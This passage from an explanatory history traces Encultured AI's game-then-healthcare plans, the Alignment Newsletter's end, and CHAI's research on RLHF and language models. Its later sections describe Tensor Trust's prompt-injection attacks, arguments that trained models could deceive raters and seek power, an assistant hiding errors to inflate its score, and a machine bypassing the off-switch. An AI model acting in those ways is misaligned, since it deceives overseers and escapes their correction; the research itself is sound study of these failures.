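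This supports the cautious half of Encultured's proposal, which is that an AI system should not be trusted outside the game if it ruins the game. The challenge to the laboratories needs more support, because it treats good behaviour in the game as an achievement. Another reader asked whether anything a game could test would bear on "scalable" alignment, meaning methods that keep working as systems become more capable, but nobody replied. A game can show how one system behaves at its present level of ability. A more capable successor would need to be tested again, and would be more likely to recognize the test.

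### Building the game

Readers also doubted that the company could make a good game. One, who had been part of several failed attempts, gave about an 80% chance that the team would be shocked by the difficulty and give up within a year. The reader had seen no job opening for a game designer and no description of what players would do.

Others answered that the team already included Brandon Reinhart, a professional developer since 1998. He had worked on *Unreal Tournament* at Epic Games and then spent 12 years at Valve, where he helped lead development of *Team Fortress 2* and *Dota 2*. The sceptical reader accepted that this was relevant but still could not tell what the game was about. Another commenter, who designed games that mix cooperation and competition, thought that people used to established genres would badly underestimate the work of inventing a new one. Reinhart's experience shows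 that someone on the team knew how to make games, but the team could still have underestimated that work.

A reader on the EA Forum suggested putting the AI into a popular game that is easy to modify, such as *Minecraft* or *Terraria*, which would be cheaper. The reply cited Reinhart's experience but did not explain why the company needed its own game. The best reason is probably the physics engine, since a world made of blocks is poorly suited to studying soft bodies. An existing game is enough for other questions, as Laidlaw and colleagues' later work in *Minecraft* showed.

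### The move to healthcare

By 2024 Encultured had left games for healthcare. The company said gaming had been a first step towards research on human–AI interaction that would be useful well beyond entertainment, and it now saw healthcare as a likely next step. Its long-term aim was "artificial general healthcare", meaning technology that could repair damage in cells, organs, people and perhaps even groups of people. It thought the theory needed to treat an autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself, might resemble the theory needed to heal a divided society. The founders had already been interested in health at many scales, but the analogy remains speculative.

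Critch gave a more urgent reason. In 2024 he put the probability that humanity would not survive the development of AI at about 85%. He assigned 35 percentage points to losing control of one of the first systems as capable as people, and another 50 to a slower process in which people in power let machines take over the economy. He thought the slower danger was more neglected, and that one defence was to strengthen industries that serve people and have no reason to serve machines. He favoured healthcare most because it helps people now and forces developers to work out how an AI system can look after someone while respecting their autonomy and consent. He also thought China and the United States would not be too alarmed by advances in each other's healthcare.

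A reader asked how such industries could keep their influence over a far more powerful machine economy. Critch answered that people must, almost by definition, keep some power if they are to survive, and that they already have some in healthcare because they are its final customers. His answer explains why he wanted to protect the industry, but not how it would win against richer ones.

Two of the arguments from 2022 had changed. Critch and Hay had chosen video games partly because governments would not find them threatening. Critch now grouped entertainment with education as a field where one country's progress could look like propaganda to another. They had also rejected healthcare because privacy rules made data hard to collect. The new business avoided that problem by not training AI on sensitive patient data, but this meant giving up much of what the game was supposed to provide.

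The company's main service, HealthcareAgents, gathers a patient's medical records, researches a health question and helps the patient prepare for a doctor's appointment. Most clients are in the United States, and they can have their data deleted afterwards. Encultured AI's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare*, online in March 2026, also offers support for clinicians and uses a second brand, BayesMed. The form does not mention safety experiments or access for outside researchers. In April 2026, Critch's website still listed him as chief executive and included theMultiplicity.ai, a tool for comparing the answers of several language models, among the company's names.

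About two years after the announcement, a reader asked Critch for a post-mortem of the game and asked whether another team should take up the idea, perhaps starting from Encultured's prototypes. Nobody replied in the thread. LessWrong lists four posts under *Encultured AI (org)*, the three from August 2022 and an appendix to the first. None announces a finished game or explains why the company stopped working on one. Without a date for that decision, the forecast that the team would give up within a year can't be checked.

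## The last Alignment Newsletters and the place of language models in CHAI's research

The Alignment Newsletter stopped in July 2022, about two weeks after it carried job advertisements for FAR and Encultured AI. Rohin Shah had started it as a PhD student at CHAI and wrote the last issues while working at DeepMind.

### The end of the newsletter

Shah sent the first issue of the Alignment Newsletter in April 2018 to himself and one test recipient. The newsletter grew within CHAI that year. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported that by September 2019 it had eight active summarizers, who could choose to be paid. It had 889 subscribers in April 2019, 2,443 in April 2021 and, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*, more than 2,600 in May 2022. But by 2021 over half of Shah's nine contributors had stopped writing summaries, and the rest seldom wrote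 any. Shah had also come to prefer explaining fewer papers at greater length, and he chose them partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment, so the newsletter depended on his spare time.

The Alignment Newsletter returned in early July 2022 with issue 172, after a break of several months. Shah apologized, saying he had been busy and "a bit tired of writing it", and said he intended to resume, though probably not every week. The issue contained only announcements, including the Inverse Scaling Prize, three kinds of job at FAR and two at Encultured. Encultured's advertisement appeared a month before its founders explained their plan, and it did not mention a game.

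Issue 173 followed on 21 July, according to the podcast directory *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. It was mostly about language models from DeepMind, Shah's employer. One of the two highlighted papers introduced Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and four times the training data. It took the same computing power to train as Gopher and did better on a wide range of tests. Shah explained that a developer with ten times the computing power should therefore make both the model and its training data about 3.2 times larger. Earlier research had suggested a model 5.5 times larger with 1.8 times the data.

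Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), his list of issues on LessWrong, ends there. The newsletter stopped without an announcement, and Wiblin and Harris (2023) still introduced it as active almost a year later in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*. By then Shah was leading DeepMind's alignment team and advising many projects. CHAI had no part in the decision, since Shah's time as a student there ended in 2020, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*.

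The issue titles also roughly show when one well-read alignment researcher began paying attention to language models. Of the 48 descriptive titles before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, only one mentions a language model, in this case a chatbot. About ten of the 72 titles from then on concern language models. CHAI's own publications shifted toward them later.

### Two progress reports compared

CHAI's progress reports from April 2022 and May 2023 give little support for the common claim that the group turned to language models and RLHF in 2022.

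In the April 2022 report, Russell described CHAI's research without discussing language models. A year later, in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, Russell (2023) wrote that ChatGPT had set off a race among technology companies and brought the dangers of AI into mainstream discussion. Yet the five research areas he listed were assistance games, recommender systems (which choose what people see online), adversarial robustness, multi-agent cooperation and social impacts.

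The publications in the second report follow the same pattern. The report lists 42 entries, or 37 papers after removing two repeats, two press articles and one untitled entry. The papers divide by subject roughly as follows.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, planning, statistical inference and other technical work | 10 |
| Learning from people and working with them | 8 |
| Multi-agent cooperation and game theory | 7 |
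| Social effects, law and governance | 6 |
| Recommender systems | 3 |
| Language models | 2 |
| Adversarial robustness | 1 |

Several papers could go in a different row, but only one of the 37 titles contains the words "language models", and none mentions RLHF. Eleven of the papers are listed under CHAI's affiliates, many of whom work at other universities. Without those, the count is 2 papers out of 26.

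CHAI had also published on language models before 2022. The April 2022 report lists two such papers by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, both from 2021. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* introduced a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that became a standard benchmark for language models. The other paper, which Andrew Critch co-wrote, tested whether models could predict people's moral judgements. The second report also lists two papers on language models.

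This comparison would not show a change that began late in 2022, because conference papers often describe work from the year before. It is better evidence of what CHAI researchers were doing in 2021 and early 2022 than of what they took up after ChatGPT.

The claim about RLHF has a different problem, because people at CHAI were already using the method. In 2021 Pieter Abbeel, one of the group's faculty, published two papers with colleagues on training simulated robots from comparisons. A teacher picks the better of two short clips of a robot's behaviour, and the rest of the process is the same as for InstructGPT.

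CHAI also had a standing criticism of RLHF. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, which won a best paper award at a 2020 workshop, Shah, Russell and others compared two designs. One learns a reward first and then acts on it, as a chatbot trained with RLHF does. The other keeps learning while it acts, as in an assistance game, so it can delay a question until the answer matters, or carry on with work that will be useful whatever the answer is.

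### The papers closest to language models

Lawrence Chan, a PhD student at CHAI, co-wrote both of the language-model papers in the 2023 report with people from outside the group. For the first, he and researchers from the nonprofit Redwood Research asked people to guess the next piece of a text, which is what language models are trained to do. People were consistently worse at it than even fairly small models. In 2022 a model could be far better than people at prediction and still write worse than they did and be much less useful for most work with language.

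Chan's second paper, with Richard Ngo and Sören Mindermann, is about where current training methods might lead. It starts with a network that first learns to predict data and then learns from human feedback. If such a system became capable enough, they argued, it could learn to deceive the people rating it, because deception sometimes earns a higher reward. It could also acquire goals that reach beyond its training and seek power to achieve them. The paper relied mostly on reasoning about future systems, since the models of the time were too weak to test much of it directly. But it departed from CHAI's usual theory, which begins with a machine designed to be uncertain about what people want.

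Rachel Freedman, another PhD student, was working on a practical weakness of RLHF. Most algorithms treat feedback as if it came from one person, although developers collect it from many. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Freedman, Peter Barnett, Justin Svegliato and Russell studied which teacher a system should ask when some make more mistakes than others. They found that asking a less reliable teacher is often more informative.

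A small example shows why this can happen. Suppose a system already knows that A is better than B and needs to find out whether the difference is 1 point or 5. A perfect teacher always chooses A, so the system can't learn the size of the difference from its answers. A teacher who chooses A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference, picks A about 73 times in 100 if the difference is 1 and about 99 times in 100 if it is 5. The system can therefore estimate the difference from how often this teacher errs, and it needs that estimate when it has to risk one good thing for another. The advantage disappears if the system is wrong about how often each teacher errs.

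In an earlier paper, Freedman and Oliver Daniels-Koch considered teachers who are each reliable on only some parts of a task. They added such teachers to an existing RLHF benchmark, and the paper won an award at a machine learning safety workshop in 2022. Both of Freedman's projects apply to the way companies train chatbots, but neither used a language model.

### CHAI's response to ChatGPT

The largest event CHAI organized in the autumn of 2022 was a workshop on "provably safe and beneficial AI", which brought 51 people to Berkeley on 7–9 October. The National Science Foundation paid for it, making it CHAI's first workshop with government funding. The participants included specialists in programming languages, control theory, safety engineering and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification. They came to draw up a research agenda for AI systems that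 people could verify, built on principles that people understand, which was a direction away from language models. A related online workshop dealt with the ethical question of what such systems ought to do.

OpenAI released ChatGPT about seven weeks after the workshop, so the workshop shows CHAI's priorities just before the release. In spring 2022 Russell had thought language models brittle and unlikely to lead far. By May 2023 he took their effects on the world much more seriously but still considered them a poor foundation. He wrote that nobody designs such a model "in the traditional sense", and that a trained network works "according to unknown principles". He cited the attack on KataGo as a vivid example of how such systems can fail. He argued that people must be able to prove that an AI system will work even in unexpected situations, not just seem to work.

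The KataGo result is good evidence for the first half of that argument, but the demand for proof is harder to meet. A proof needs an exact statement of what the system should do, and Russell himself argues against the standard model on the grounds that nobody can write down a complete and correct objective. Assistance games partly solve this problem, because a theorem about them can show that the machine will benefit the person whatever the person's preferences are. The theorem still has to assume something about how people behave, as the off-switch results do. An ordinary language model also contains no explicit beliefs about the user's preferences for such a theorem to describe.

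CHAI responded to ChatGPT mainly through policy and publicity. Russell called its release an important opportunity to pay more attention to regulation. In the first five months of 2023 he attended a meeting on AI at 10 Downing Street, spoke to the staff of several US senators and advised negotiators on the European Union's AI Act. In March he also signed the open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. The report's selection of his articles and interviews includes 5 from before ChatGPT's release and 32 from the six months after it. CHAI's policy work was already expanding before the release, and it had hired a full-time policy fellow in May 2022.

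Language models first appeared as a named research subject at CHAI's annual workshop in June 2023. The workshop's eight subjects included "LLM alignment" (LLM stands for large language model), "well-founded AI" and cooperative AI. More than 200 people attended, the most at any CHAI workshop until then.

### Research on RLHF and language models after 2022

In July 2023 Stephen Casper, Xander Davies and more than two dozen colleagues published *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of over 250 papers. They sorted the problems with RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the final training of the system. They also separated problems that better RLHF could solve, such as careless labelling, from those that require something else. The‌ latter group includes the difficulty people have judging work that is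 too hard for them, and the fact that one reward function cannot represent a society whose members want different things.

This was only partly a CHAI paper. Casper was at MIT, as was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a senior author who had left CHAI for a post there. Freedman, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan contributed from Berkeley. Other contributors were Claudia Shi, one of FAR's first leaders, and Jérémy Scheurer and Tomasz Korbak, who had led two of FAR's earliest papers. By 2023 people from CHAI and FAR were working on the same questions about language models, in a collaboration that neither organization ran.

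*Tensor Trust* (2023) was much closer to being CHAI's own project. A PhD student there, Sam Toyer, led it, and Russell was among the co-authors. It was an online game about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads so that the model obeys them instead of its owner. Each player protected a pretend bank account by writing instructions for a language model, which was supposed to grant access only to someone who entered a secret code. Other players tried to break in, and some succeeded by tricking the model into revealing the code or granting access without it.

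The players produced more than 100,000 attacks. Toyer and colleagues turned a selection of them into two tests, one for each kind of attack, and found that many language models were vulnerable to both. Some strategies from the game also worked against real applications built on language models. The project put into practice, on a small scale, Encultured's 2022 proposal to have the public generate safety data by playing a game. But this game was much simpler, and it measured whether a model could resist its users, whereas Encultured had wanted to know whether an AI system could live among users without spoiling things for them.

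*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), by Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues including Russell, Dragan and Scott Emmons, is the work that best connects CHAI's older theory to RLHF. It analyzes what happens when the person giving feedback sees only part of what the system did. For example, an assistant tries to install software, succeeding half the time, and an evaluator reads the log. The evaluator gives 10 points for a log showing success, 0 for one full of errors, and 8 for a blank one, assuming that things probably went well.

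| What the assistant does | Installations that succeed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Works normally and shows errors | 50% | 5 |
| Works normally and hides errors | 50% | 9 |
| Works carelessly and hides errors | 30% | 8.6 |

RLHF rewards the assistant for hiding its errors, and even careless work with hidden errors scores far better than honest work. Lang and colleagues called this deceptive inflation. They also described an opposite failure, overjustification, in which the system wastes effort making good work visible, for example by producing long logs nobody wanted. They proved that, under their assumptions, whenever RLHF with a partly informed evaluator produces behaviour worse than the best available, that behaviour shows at least one of these two failures.

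The evaluator in this model makes no careless mistakes about what is on the screen, so hiring more attentive labelers would not solve the problem. Developers could do better by modelling what the evaluator saw and believed. Sometimes they can then learn all they need to know about the evaluator's goals. In other cases, different goals would have produced exactly the same feedback, and developers cannot tell which is right, however much feedback they collect.

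Russell and Emmons also helped write *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which applies the same idea to the off-switch. In the original game, a machine would always let a perfectly rational person decide. In the new game, a machine that knows things the person doesn't may sometimes do better to go ahead without asking, even though both want the same outcome. This weakens the best-known result of CHAI's early theory where it would matter most, when a machine knows far more than the people overseeing it.

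CHAI researchers kept working on assistance games after the move to language models. In 2025, CHAI student Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, presented AssistanceZero, a Minecraft assistant that adapted the search method of DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. They added a network that predicts what the person will do next and what reward the assistant will receive, so that the assistant can plan while still unsure what the person is building. They presented it as an alternative to RLHF and hoped that the same approach could eventually train language models. In 2026 Russell was still working on the theory with Ananthakrishnan and colleagues. They developed efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, but these are still a long way from being applicable to chatbot conversations.
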